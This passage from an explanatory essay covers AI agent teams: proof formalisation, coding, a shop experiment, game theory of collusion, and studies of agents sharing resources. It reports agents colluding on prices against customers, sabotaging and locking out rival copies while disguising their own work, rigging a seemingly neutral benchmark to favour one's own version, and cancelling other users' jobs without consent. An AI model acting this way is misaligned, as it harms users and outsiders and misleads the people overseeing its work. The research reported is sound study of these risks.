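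Pappu and colleagues found that a team of copies of one model can do worse than a mixed team and no better than a single copy working alone. Three copies of o3-mini scored 56.0%, while a mixed team using the same ten strategies scored 66.7%. The three copies also scored slightly less than one o3-mini playing every role. On knowledge and logic, three copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash likewise did slightly worse than one.

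Copies are still useful when there is a lot of work to share, as in the search for security flaws. Different instructions can help them specialise, as in the market that Qi and colleagues built, but can only partly replace the differences in training, memories and habits that people bring to a team. An engineer who has seen a bridge fail may notice a danger that a hundred copies of a colleague would miss.

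Using several models restores some of this variety, but perhaps less than an owner would expect. The finding that two models often choose the same wrong answer comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues. The paper also found that larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers. If this continues, owners may gain the least from combining the models they most want to combine. That strengthens the case for adding a weaker model that makes different mistakes, as in the example of experts and novices.

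### Which tasks favour a team

If the aim is speed, the best guide to whether a team of agents will help is how much of the work splits into independent parts. Mieczkowski and colleagues changed only the dependencies between tasks, so their experiment is strong evidence for this. An owner can often estimate how much of the work is independent in advance by listing which parts have to wait for others. If most do, one agent will usually be cheaper and almost as fast.

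Running one agent several times can help an owner decide whether a team would solve harder problems. If the agent nearly always succeeds, it does not need a team. If it succeeds only sometimes, more attempts may be enough, provided that someone can recognise a right answer. If it keeps making the same mistake, more copies will probably make it too, and a different model or new information would be more useful. The mixed team's results in mathematics suggest that teamwork is most valuable when members have different parts of the solution and can check each other's contributions.

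These gains may be largest on problems that are slightly too hard for one agent. Pappu and colleagues had to use older models to leave room for improvement, and Lattimer and colleagues selected very hard problems for a newer model. As models improve, single agents will probably take over many of the tasks on which teams do better today, and teams will probably become useful for problems that neither single agents nor teams can solve yet.

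How well agents work together doesn't reliably predict how they treat outsiders. In Anthropic's pricing experiments, for example, agents easily coordinated at their customers' expense, even though they were supposed to compete.

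## Large agent teams at work

In August 2026 several dozen Claude agents spent 11 days formalising Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n above 2. Formalising a proof means writing out every step in a language that a computer can check. Wiles's proof takes 129 pages, but it skips steps that experts find obvious and builds on a lot of earlier mathematics. The agents' version, written in Lean, has 13 million lines and about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anthropic, which published the result in September, said mathematicians had expected the job to take years.

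### How the agents divided the proof

Anthropic's first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, but then lost track of what the team had done and stopped working together effectively. They also duplicated each other's work, according to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026). DAPLab, a Columbia University research group, helped build Prove2Me, the platform that solved the problem.

Prove2Me keeps a graph that links each statement in a project to the smaller statements it follows from. Any agent can split a statement into parts, look up which parts still need a proof, and work on one of them. Each statement also has a description in ordinary language, so an agent can search for a result that a teammate has already proved.

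Suppose theorem A follows from B and C, and C follows from D and E. On Prove2Me, five agents can work on all five statements at once, because the agent proving A needs to know exactly what B and C state, but not how to prove them. Lean can check that A follows from B and C before either is proved. In most other kinds of work, nobody can finish a task until the tasks it depends on are done. Such dependencies slowed down the programming teams that Mieczkowski and colleagues tested, but they matter much less on Prove2Me.

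Anthropic's day-by-day account, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, describes how an agent proved the last open statement at about 10 pm on the eleventh and final day of the run. Within seconds the platform marked the whole theorem as proved, because agents had already written all the proofs that depended on that statement.

With this approach, a proof of A is useless if B turns out to be false. Lean gives little warning of this, because a false statement looks like one that nobody has proved yet, so other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only reasoned about. Both ran the same model, so copies can catch some of each other's mistakes if they approach a problem differently.

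Prove2Me checks each proof separately, so the team also had to recheck the finished work as a whole to rule out circular reasoning, such as two proofs that each rely on the other. A separate program confirmed that the agents had proved the intended theorem and not a subtly different one.

People wrote none of the mathematics, and the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. The researcher Tianyi Peng occasionally told the agents which parts were urgent. But the agents built on Lean's main library of mathematics, which people had spent years writing, and adapted 106 files from two other projects. Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London led one of these projects, an effort to formalise the same theorem. He thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what formalisation can now do, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat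 by hand says Claude did it*.

### The same theorem with a thousand agents

In November, Anthropic repeated the job with 1,000 agents, but without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, calls this a toy experiment. One agent was the lead and the other 999 were helpers. Anthropic told the lead to divide up the work, and told the helpers to expect tasks from the lead and ask about anything unclear. The agents had to work out the rest of the organisation themselves.

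If every helper had asked one question, the lead would have had less than two minutes for each, so the team needed to coordinate without going through the lead. Agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. A database like this can process thousands of changes without mixing them up, so if two agents try to claim the same lemma, the second can see that it is already taken.

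The proofs went into a shared Git repository, which records every version of each file. Each agent worked on its own branch, a separate copy of the files, and asked to merge finished proofs into the main version, where a grader checked them. An agent eventually loses the details of its earlier work, but the database and repository kept them for the whole team, much as a company's files preserve details that its employees forget.

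Hardware limits were also an obstacle to growth. When Anthropic ran about 100 agents on one shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Giving each agent its own small virtual machine solved this. None of the agents in the final run had internet access, and a program checked each command before it ran, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about how such a team would treat outsiders.

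The team finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as the first team. But the two teams differed in much more than the number of agents.

| | First version | November rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
| Model | Comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
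| Shared memory | Prove2Me | Database and Git |
| Direction | Occasional advice from a researcher | A lead agent |
| Starting material | The goal and existing libraries | Also 59 milestones, their definitions and 47 proved lemmas |

The team had a big head start because Anthropic gave it 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones toward it) and a one-sentence sketch of the route. The first team had to find its own milestones, and some of its statements turned out to be false. The 47 lemmas came from that team's finished proof.

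The rerun was nine times as fast because it needed a third as many tokens and the team produced them about three times as fast, at roughly 70 million an hour instead of 23 million. Having more agents can easily explain the faster output, but it is a poor explanation for the lower token count, because larger teams usually need more tokens to get the same result. A better model and the head start are more likely reasons for the lower count, although better coordination may also have prevented some duplicated work.

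If "dozens" means about 50, the team became twenty times as large but wrote only three times as fast, so the average agent in November wrote about 15% as many tokens per hour as before. Many agents may have spent much of their time waiting for work or for Lean to check a file.

To measure the effect of team size, Anthropic would have to run teams of 50 and 1,000 agents with the same model, tools, starting material and token budget. A single agent would also be a useful comparison, but if it wrote 100 tokens a second, it would take about 230 days to write 2 billion tokens.

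Some well-known theorems can be formalised with far fewer resources. Anthropic also reports that its researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's three primes theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The agents worked together entirely through Prove2Me and finished in three days. Fermat's Last Theorem was a much larger job, so this result does not show that three subscriptions would have been enough for it.

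### How much credit does teamwork deserve?

All of these projects translated proofs that mathematicians already had. OpenAI used a much larger team to find a new one. Patel (2026) reports in *Noam Brown* that 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and used 130 billion tokens to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Patel estimates that a person working normal hours would need 4,000 years to do as much thinking.

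Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, told Patel in September that teamwork deserved less than 10% of the credit for this result. He thought OpenAI succeeded mainly because it had trained a very strong general model, and that the agent team attracted attention because it was new. The remark appears in a Chinese translation of the interview, 林 (2026), *OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品*.

This was an expert's judgment. Brown acknowledged that OpenAI had not tested how long a single agent would need, and that its published tests went up to only about 16 agents. In some of those tests, four agents were twice as fast as one, at twice the cost. The pattern continued with 16 agents, though slightly less efficiently.

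Ord's estimates allow a rough guess at what one agent would have needed. Each of the 10,000 agents used 13 million tokens on average. If Ord's exponent is 0.5, the team did as well as one agent using 100 times that many, or 1.3 billion. At 100 tokens a second, this agent would take about five months. With an exponent of 0.68, it would take just over two years. These numbers extrapolate very far from results for small teams, and one agent might lose track of the problem over such a long time. But they suggest that Brown can be right about where the ability came from even if the team reached the answer far sooner than one agent would have.

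The credit is hard to divide into percentages, because 10,000 agents running a weaker model might have found nothing, and a single agent running OpenAI's model might still be working on the problem. Brown's estimate also applies to only one result in mathematics, so it doesn't show how much teamwork contributes in general.

OpenAI's agents had less fixed structure than Anthropic's. Any agent could message any other at any time, and the message went straight into the text the recipient was working from. Brown said the agents developed their own way of organising, although OpenAI had suggested sensible ways to communicate and the model had learned about organisations from human writing. Agents do not reliably organise themselves. Imas and colleagues cite OpenAI researchers who found that agents in training easily fall into working independently instead of dividing up the work.

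### Work that is harder to check

Proofs are unusually well suited to large teams of agents. A lemma means the same thing to every agent that uses it, so very little gets lost when one agent passes work to another. A computer can also reject a bad proof before anyone builds on it, so a thousand agents can make many mistakes without ruining the result.

Some software comes close to this. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. The compiler cost about $20,000 to produce and could build the Linux operating system's kernel for three types of processor. The kernel is a demanding test because a compiler that gets small details wrong is likely to fail on it.

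Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had a harder time when a large team of agents built a web browser from scratch. The browser worked as a proof of concept but was far from polished. A browser has to look right and feel pleasant to use, and a program can't easily test for that.

Cursor then redesigned how the team worked and compared the old and new versions on another job, rebuilding the database program SQLite from its documentation. The new team passed 80% of a hidden set of tests in four hours, while Cursor had to pause the old one before its second hour because it was getting out of control. Both versions had the same models and time limit, so this comparison is better evidence than the two Fermat runs that organisation matters, although the versions may have used different numbers of tokens.

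In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius chose products, set prices and answered customers. Anthropic's staff soon found they could talk it into discounts, and it sold some items, such as tungsten cubes, at a loss.

Anthropic later added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as the shop's chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. However, Cash approved Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and it handed out more refunds and store credit. The two agents sometimes chatted through the night about "eternal transcendence". The shop started to make money, but Anthropic thought this may have been in spite of Cash. Anthropic found it more useful to make Claudius look up prices and delivery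 times before promising anything to a customer.

Cash was also a Claude agent, so it probably shared Claudius's eagerness to please. In the Fermat project, a reviewer with the same weakness as the author could waste the team's time, but Lean would still reject a false proof. The shop had no similar check to block a bad refund decision. The shop also shows that agents can treat outsiders well while working badly as a team, since the customers benefited from decisions that hurt the business.

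Project Vend had only a few agents, and they ran on models much weaker than those of late 2026, so it cannot show how a thousand current agents would run a company. A more recent case suggests that part of the problem remains. The Japanese company Rakuten uses agents built on Claude Fable 5 in all its departments, and they close issues about ten times as fast as before. But Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* concludes that adding agents does not add judgment, and that Rakuten's progress increasingly depends on people who can decide whether the work is good. Because Anthropic wrote this to promote its product, the admission is more credible than the speed figure.

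Some work also has to wait for the outside world. Naam notes that token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold, while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. Experiments need time on scarce computer chips, and researchers often need one result before they can plan the next experiment. A shop likewise must wait to learn whether customers will come back. By Amdahl's law, these delays limit how much even a very large team can speed up the work.

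Companies can still find jobs that resemble proofs. A thousand agents could check a million invoices against orders and delivery records, because each invoice is separate and a mismatch is easy to confirm. Decisions about which late-paying customers deserve another chance are harder to check, because the company may not learn for a year whether it chose well.

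## Do human collectives cooperate with outsiders?

Some researchers expect a network of people and machines to become more benevolent as it becomes more intelligent. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen has defended this view for over twenty years. In *The Global Brain as a New Utopia* (2002), he predicts that a "global brain", made up of everyone on Earth and the computers that connect them, will help to eliminate conflicts. In *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence* (2013), he expects it to become omnibenevolent, meaning that it will aim at the greatest happiness for the greatest number. In *Global Brain*, Last (2020) also thinks such a network may lead to more cooperation.

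The global brain includes everybody, so its benevolence would be towards its own members. Applying the prediction to a company, a country or a team of AI agents requires the further claim that collectives also treat outsiders well.

Heylighen (2007), in *The Global Superorganism*, comes closest to making that claim. In early societies, people mostly cooperated within a family, village or clan, and often distrusted outsiders or were even hostile to them. Heylighen suggests that cooperation generally extends to more people as a society develops, and notes that countries with more trust and less corruption tend to have a higher quality of life. But these statistics describe behaviour within countries, and a country whose citizens trust each other may still overfish its neighbours' waters. It is also unclear how much trust contributes to prosperity and how much it results from it.

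Russell reports in *The Global Brain* that anthropologists have found little conflict and aggression in tribal groups whose members' activities support the group. This is weak evidence about how groups treat outsiders, because members of a tribe can live peacefully with each other and still fight their neighbours.

Heylighen's reasons for optimism deserve more attention than these correlations. Countries that depend on each other have more to lose from war, and a more efficient economy leaves them less to fight over. Nobody controls the whole network, and people who dislike what it does can stop using it. Game theorists add that two parties who expect to meet again have a reason to behave well.

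### Trade and conquest

A collective can gain from trading with outsiders even if the outsiders are worse at everything. Suppose a person in one village can catch 10 fish or gather 10 baskets of berries in a day, while a person in the next village can catch 2 fish or gather 6 baskets. To catch one more fish, the first village gives up one basket of berries and the second gives up three. If the first village trades fish to the second for two baskets each, both villages gain one basket per fish.

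However, this only shows that trade is better than no contact. If berry patches are scarce and the first village seizes its neighbour's patches, its people can gather 10 baskets a day there instead of 6. The village may then gain more from conquest than from trade, unless it loses too much in the fighting.

Good cooperation inside a group can make conquest easier. Heylighen (1992), in *Evolution, Selfishness and Cooperation* and a companion paper, tries to explain how altruism could spread between groups. Less altruistic groups might imitate a more successful one. But Heylighen also considers whether an altruistic group might win a war because it is better organised and then impose its culture on the losers, while its members remain altruistic towards each other throughout.

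Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, also sees competition for resources as a possible danger from AI. Heylighen argues that today's language models have no drive to dominate people, because developers select them for being useful, but that agents that could copy themselves independently might come to compete with people for electricity. If this is right, how a collective treats outsiders depends more on what it needs to grow than on how intelligent it is.

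### When repeated dealings make cooperation pay

The prisoner's dilemma is a simple model of why two parties might fail to cooperate. Suppose a company and a supplier each choose to cooperate or cheat. The table shows the company's payoffs, and the supplier's payoffs follow the same pattern.

| | Supplier cooperates | Supplier cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Company cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Company cheats | 5 | 1 |

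If the company and the supplier meet only once, the company does better by cheating whatever the supplier does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the supplier cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the supplier cheats. The supplier is in the same position, so both cheat and get 1, although both could have had 3 by cooperating.

In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod studied what happens when the same players meet repeatedly in a prisoner's dilemma. He held two tournaments for computer programs that played this game, and a very simple program called tit for tat won both. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

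It is easiest to work out when cooperation pays if the supplier uses a harsher strategy, permanent retaliation. The supplier cooperates until the company cheats, and then cheats forever. Let w be the chance, after each meeting, that the two will meet again. If the company always cooperates, it can expect:

3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1−w)

If it cheats, it gets 5 once and then 1 in every later meeting:

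5 + w + w² + … = 5 + w/(1−w)

Cooperating is at least as good if 3/(1−w) ≥ 5 + w/(1−w). Multiplying both sides by 1−w gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, so:

w ≥ 1/2

If the chance of meeting again is 80%, cooperation earns 15 on average and cheating earns 9. If it is 20%, cooperation earns 3.75 and cheating earns 5.25.

Tit for tat needs a higher chance of meeting again than permanent retaliation does, at least two thirds, because it forgives. The company can cheat in one round, accept a payoff of 0 in the next to restore good relations, and then cheat again. Permanent retaliation prevents this, but it could also end the relationship for good if the supplier mistakes one late parcel for cheating.

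Even when the company and the supplier are likely enough to meet again, they may not cooperate. If the company expects the supplier to cheat every time, it should cheat too. Heylighen points out that a population in which everybody always cheats is stable, since a lone cooperator can only lose. Relatives who are already inclined to help each other could get cooperation started, but a company and a stranger lack that inclination.

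The threshold also depends on the payoffs. In general, w must be at least:

(gain from cheating once − gain from cooperating) / (gain from cheating once − gain after retaliation)

Here the threshold is (5−3)/(5−1), or one half. Heylighen's version of the game, with payoffs of 10, 5, 0 and −10, has the same threshold. But if the company in the first game could gain 11 instead of 5 by cheating once, the threshold would rise to 0.8. If growth lets a company cheat more profitably, the prospect of future business may no longer deter it from cheating.

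### Outsiders who cannot retaliate

Suppose the company and the supplier know they will meet exactly ten times. Both will cheat in the tenth meeting, because nobody can retaliate afterward. Cooperating in the ninth therefore cannot earn either of them better treatment in the tenth, so they will cheat in the ninth too. The same reasoning applies all the way back to the first meeting. Real people often cooperate for a while in such games, but a builder who is about to leave town still has less reason to do a good job than one who is staying.

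Cheating is also more tempting if the outsider may not notice it. Suppose the supplier detects each act of cheating with probability q and never suspects the company wrongly. The company should then cooperate only if:

w ≥ 1/(1+q)

To sustain cooperation, the chance of meeting again must be at least 50% if the supplier always notices cheating, and at least 80% if it notices a quarter of the time. If the supplier never notices, no future relationship is long enough to prevent cheating. A food company that dilutes its olive oil may therefore cheat even its most loyal customers for years if they don't notice.

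Finally, a weak outsider's retaliation may do little harm. If a supermarket still earns 2.5 per round after a small farm stops cooperating, the probability of meeting again needed to sustain cooperation rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If the supermarket still earns 3 or more, it will not cooperate even if the two are certain to meet again. This helps explain why rivals and governments of similar strength restrain companies better than individual customers can. People who live downwind of a factory and buy nothing from it may be able to retaliate only through a court or a government.

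Heylighen doubts that reciprocity can explain cooperation in large societies, because people there often have no opportunity to return a favour or punish a cheat. Shared norms can fill this gap if members of a group can recognise each other. Heylighen gives an example from the psychologist Donald Campbell: the Luo of Kenya knock out two of their men's front teeth, while the neighbouring Kipsigis enlarge a hole in their ears. People can trust a stranger who has their group's sign without first negotiating. The same norm can make people more generous to strangers in their own group without extending that help to outsiders.

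### Divided power and members who object

A network with nobody in charge can harm outsiders without planning to, though it may be unable to carry out a deliberate plan to harm them. Heylighen's example is a car buyer who can pay extra for a catalytic converter, which makes the exhaust less poisonous. Suppose a town has 10,000 drivers, a converter costs £500, and each one prevents £2,000 of harm, spread evenly among the drivers. A driver who buys one gets only 20p of the benefit, so nobody buys one. Everyone ends up £1,500 worse off than if they had all bought one.

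The drivers at least have a reason to agree to compulsory converters. If the wind carries all the exhaust to the next town, they lose that reason, and dividing power among them does not protect the town's residents. Schneider (2024), a philosopher, raises a similar worry about AI: services from different companies may organise themselves into larger systems that are hard to understand and that existing alignment methods cannot control.

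Members can restrain a collective by objecting or leaving, but they often do so to protect themselves. Principia Cybernetica's *Human society* (1995) draws on work by Heylighen and Campbell, who argued that what is best for an organisation continually conflicts with what is best for its members. This conflict gives employees plenty of reasons to object to long hours or low pay, but they have less reason to object when their firm profits by harming strangers, especially if those profits pay for their bonuses.

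Heylighen argues that groups stay cooperative because members constantly reinforce each other's beliefs by talking and imitating, so someone who wants to act selfishly finds little support. But the same pressure could silence someone who thinks the group should treat outsiders better. Members are more likely to protect outsiders if they can complain to a newspaper or a regulator, because then they do not have to persuade their colleagues first.

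### Groups and individuals in the same games

Psychologists have tested whether groups behave differently from individuals by giving both the same choices. In a typical experiment, three people discuss a prisoner's dilemma and agree on a move against another group of three, while other participants play one against one. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) combined 130 comparisons from games like this, in which cooperating and competing both have advantages, and found that groups generally compete more with each other than individuals do.

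They attribute the difference to greater fear and greed between groups. In the game above, a fearful group cheats because it expects the other group to cheat and would rather get 1 than 0. A greedy group expects the other to cooperate and cheats to get 5 instead of 3. Discussion can encourage both fear and greed, since one member may warn that the other side is untrustworthy and another may point out how much the group could gain by cheating. Members also share responsibility for the decision, which makes it easier to act selfishly.

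Fear and greed require different remedies. If a court compensates a group that gets cheated, raising its payoff from 0 to 1, the group no longer has to fear cooperating. But it can still gain by cheating a group that cooperates. A fine of at least 2 for cheating would remove that gain.

The economics review *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* (Charness and Sutter, 2012) similarly concludes, mostly from laboratory experiments, that groups tend to follow the standard predictions of game theory more closely than individuals do. These predictions usually assume that players care only about their own payoff. Individuals are more subject to biases and limits on their reasoning, but they also give more weight to social considerations such as fairness, so groups can make fewer mistakes without being kinder.

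Charness and Sutter, in *Suggested further reading*, describe an experiment by Bornstein and Yaniv on the ultimatum game. One side proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other side rejects the offer, both get nothing. Groups of three offered less than individuals did and were willing to accept less. Both choices are closer to what game theory predicts for players who care only about money.

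Groups do not behave worse than individuals in every game. In an experiment by Kugler, Bornstein and colleagues (2007), one side could send money to the other, the amount tripled on the way, and the recipient chose how much to return. Groups were more cautious about relying on outsiders and sent less than individuals did, but they were just as trustworthy when they received money.

Insko, Schopler and colleagues found in 2001 that the difference between groups and individuals shrinks when players expect to deal with each other again, as the repeated game would suggest. Experience can also reduce or even reverse the difference. John Kagel and Peter McGee (2016) had individuals and two-person teams play a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The teams cooperated less than the individuals at first, but soon cooperated more. Their discussions showed that they had realised cooperation would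 earn them more, even though they expected the other side to cheat near the end. Following self-interest more closely can therefore make a group more cooperative when cooperation earns more.

Leaders who answer to their members may be worse for outsiders. Pinter, Insko and colleagues (2007) found that leaders who were accountable to their group were more competitive than individuals, while guilt-prone leaders who were not accountable were no more competitive than individuals. Accountability to members who could object seems to have pushed leaders to win more for the group.

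All these experiments used small groups, and most used small sums of money. Conversable Economist's *Are groups more rational than individuals* (2012) quotes Charness and Sutter as noting that firms often consist of interacting and overlapping groups. Firms also have reputations, lawyers and regulators. The experiments are therefore good evidence that forming a group does not in itself make people more generous to outsiders, but weaker evidence that real companies are more selfish than the people who work in them.

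### Cartels and the number of sellers

Cooperation within a cartel can cause harm even when every member keeps its promises. Suppose two sellers have no production costs, and the price in pounds is 100 minus the total number of items they sell. If they agree to sell 25 items each, the price is £50 and together they earn £2,500. If each independently chooses its most profitable quantity, they sell about 33 items each at about £33, and together they earn £2,222.

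Cooperating therefore earns the sellers an extra £278. Customers lose £972, measured by the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they paid. Better cooperation between the firms leaves sellers and customers together £694 worse off.

The repeated game also explains what holds a cartel together. Suppose several sellers offer the same product, customers always buy from the cheapest, and the cartel earns £100 a month. If there are four sellers, each earns £25. One that slightly undercuts the others can take nearly £100 once, but the price war that follows leaves it with nothing. With n sellers, keeping to the agreement pays only if the chance of another month of business is at least:

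1 − 1/n

This is one half for two sellers, three quarters for four and nine tenths for ten. Adding sellers reduces each one's share, but not the amount it can gain by cheating.

In *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (2004), Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler had two to five sellers repeatedly choose how much to produce. Pairs sometimes colluded by holding back output, but groups of four or five did not. Extra sellers also benefit customers when no one colludes. In the example above, four sellers acting independently would sell 20 items each, and the price would fall to £20.

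Later experiments mostly agree, according to *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*. Roux and Thöni (2015) reproduced the result when sellers could not punish each other directly. Fonseca and colleagues (2018) found that sellers who could not communicate colluded more as their number fell from six to four to two. Waichman and colleagues (2014) found more collusion between two sellers than among three, but the difference was not statistically significant for managers.

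Short experiments may underestimate collusion. Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2015) ran markets with two or three sellers for 1,200 rounds. The sellers competed fiercely for the first 25 to 50 rounds, then slowly became more collusive. Real companies may have years to learn to collude, and they can talk to each other even when the law forbids it.

Talking can let a larger group collude. In the 1990s, five companies fixed the world price of lysine, an additive for animal feed. They agreed how much each would sell and reported their sales to each other, which made cheating hard to hide. The FBI secretly recorded some of their meetings, and on one tape an executive at Archer Daniels Midland, one of the five, called the company's competitors its friends and its customers its enemies.

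Competition authorities fight cartels by making their members distrust each other. In the original prisoner's dilemma story, police question two suspects separately and offer to free one who gives evidence against the other. The US Department of Justice makes a similar offer to cartels, in which the first company to confess can avoid prosecution. When a member accepts, the cartel breaks up and prices fall, which benefits customers. So cooperation inside a group does not by itself predict cooperation with outsiders. It matters more whether outsiders can find out what the group is doing and penalize it for continuing.

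## Do groups of AI agents cooperate with outsiders?

Suppose two delivery companies use AI agents to schedule their vans at a shared loading bay. The agents might fail to cooperate and keep booking the same slots, so that both companies' vans have to queue. They might take turns, which gets everyone's parcels out sooner and harms nobody. Or they might take turns and also agree to raise their delivery charges, which is collusion. Someone watching only the loading bay couldn't tell whether the agents were also fixing prices.

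Two companies are outsiders to each other, but when they are considered as one group, the outsiders are their customers. When researchers give agents different owners, they usually measure only how those owners fare, so their results provide little evidence about how the customers fare.

### Three copies with incompatible orders

Anthropic tested what happens when agents accidentally interfere with each other. Three copies of one Claude model had four hours to rewrite a program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic based the test on behaviour it had seen in real use.

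With every model Anthropic tested, agents whose work kept disappearing soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose rather than following conflicting instructions. They locked each other out, sabotaged each other's work and sometimes disguised their own.

Anthropic ran 120 trials with each model. Most trials with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent shutting out the others by force or were unsettled when time ran out. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. Agents that reached a truce often apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a person to sort out the conflicting instructions. But in some trials with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force and only later gave the others their access back, so a high rate of truces does not mean that the agents behaved well from the start.

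A truce could also leave users without what they had asked for. In several Mythos 5 trials, the agents agreed to test their versions' performance and keep the winner. In one trial, the agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents abandoned the jobs their users had given them. A user who needed the program in Go to fit the rest of a company's software would not have got it.

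Variengien had raised the possibility that copies of one model might identify with each other instead of with their owners. The three agents in this experiment had identical weights and still fought, which suggests that copies do not automatically identify with each other, at least when they start out unaware of each other.

Agents can also harm each other's users without hostility. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

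### One agent each, or one agent for everyone

The three rewriting jobs could not all succeed, but people's requests usually conflict only partly. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five models on 77 scenarios in which a sensible compromise existed. In some trials each user had a separate agent, and in others a single agent, the coordinator, served everyone. The individual requests were easy enough for current models, so the differences in results mostly reflect coordination.

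In one set of scenarios, researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs, such as 100 million tokens for four researchers whose jobs needed 288 million. In another set, programmers had to add code to a shared project before a deadline. In a third, patients competed for appointments at a fully booked clinic, where fitting in an urgent patient meant moving a routine one. In the last, groups of people shared a food order or a booking, and one member had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish.

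The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5. The percentages in the first two rows are shares of the best achievable value. In the clinic, success meant that the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

| What users shared | Separate agents that could exchange messages | One agent for everyone | What helped the separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | A team lead |
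| Queue for adding code | 81% | 92% | Knowing which changes mattered most |
| Clinic appointments | 71% | 84% | Firmer booking instructions |
| Group orders and bookings | Honoured the request about half as often as the coordinator | Honoured it about twice as often | Having to read messages before paying |

Many agents sharing the computing budget did nothing. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents took some action, but in teams of sixteen only 10% did. The larger teams also faced different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole drop. Paliskara and colleagues think no agent took responsibility for deciding which jobs should come first.

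Some agents instead cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent. Agents running GPT and Qwen models did so about four to seven times per trial, Sonnet 5 agents did so about once every two trials, and Opus 5 agents never did. Trials in which this happened usually produced work of greater total value, so judging agents only by total output might favor those that interfere with other users' jobs.

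In the clinic, when each patient gave all the facts in one call, separate agents running GPT-5.6-terra succeeded 89.6% of the time, almost the same as the coordinator's 89.9%. When the facts arrived over several calls, the separate agents' success rate fell to 44.9% and the coordinator's to 70.2%. Opus 5 agents did better when they could not message each other, perhaps because they could still read shared patient notes.

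In the group orders, the agent that paid had nearly always been sent the special request, but across four models it had seen the request by the time it paid in only 47% to 67% of trials. Agents honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time if they had seen it and 19% to 36% if they had not. In most trials, at least one agent also made a change that went against the request, such as removing the item somebody wanted.

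A remedy that worked in one setting did not always work in another. Adding a lead helped teams of every size share the computing budget, and with four or eight users, a lead told to rank jobs by value did better than the coordinator. But in the group orders, letting only a lead pay worked about as well as rerunning the trial unchanged. Of the Opus 5 trials that had failed, 47% succeeded with a lead and 46% succeeded when rerun. Blocking payment until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73%.

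In the clinic, the best instructions told agents to book a same-day visit instead of offering an alternative, to act on information from relatives, and to finish booking before ending a call. These instructions raised Opus 5's success rate from 71% to 95%, higher than the coordinator's 84%, although the coordinator might also have improved with the same instructions.

All of these remedies need someone who can impose them. A clinic can tell every agent that uses its calendar to follow a rule, but separate companies may have no common authority. A coordinating agent does not always solve this either. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that most AI assistants are built to satisfy one main user. Rival companies might refuse to share their plans with the same agent.

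Paliskara and colleagues plan to release 74 of the scenarios as a benchmark, MAMUBench, so other researchers should be able to check whether newer models do better. Running the benchmark will be expensive, since one pass through the scenarios with separate Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens.

### Cooperation that has to last

An agent may cooperate today and still use up something that everyone needs next year. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests this with a simulation called GovSim. In one version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. After each month's fishing, the remaining fish double, up to that limit, so the agents can take 10 tons each every month forever.

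Suppose they take 12 tons each instead. The lake falls from 100 tons to 40 and recovers to 80. The next month it falls to 20 and recovers to 40. In the third month they want 60 tons but only 40 are left, so they catch everything. Each agent has caught 32 tons, compared with the 120 it would have caught in a year of moderate fishing.

Most of the 15 models Piatti and colleagues tested never made the shared resource last the full 12 months. The best, GPT-4o, did so in 53% of runs. Letting agents talk reduced overuse by 21%, and asking them to consider what would happen if everybody did the same also helped. These results suggest that the agents failed partly because they did not foresee the consequences, which is easier to fix than if they were determined to take more than their share. When a selfish newcomer joined a group of GPT-4o agents, the resource lasted in 33% of runs. That is three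 fewer successes in 15 runs, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

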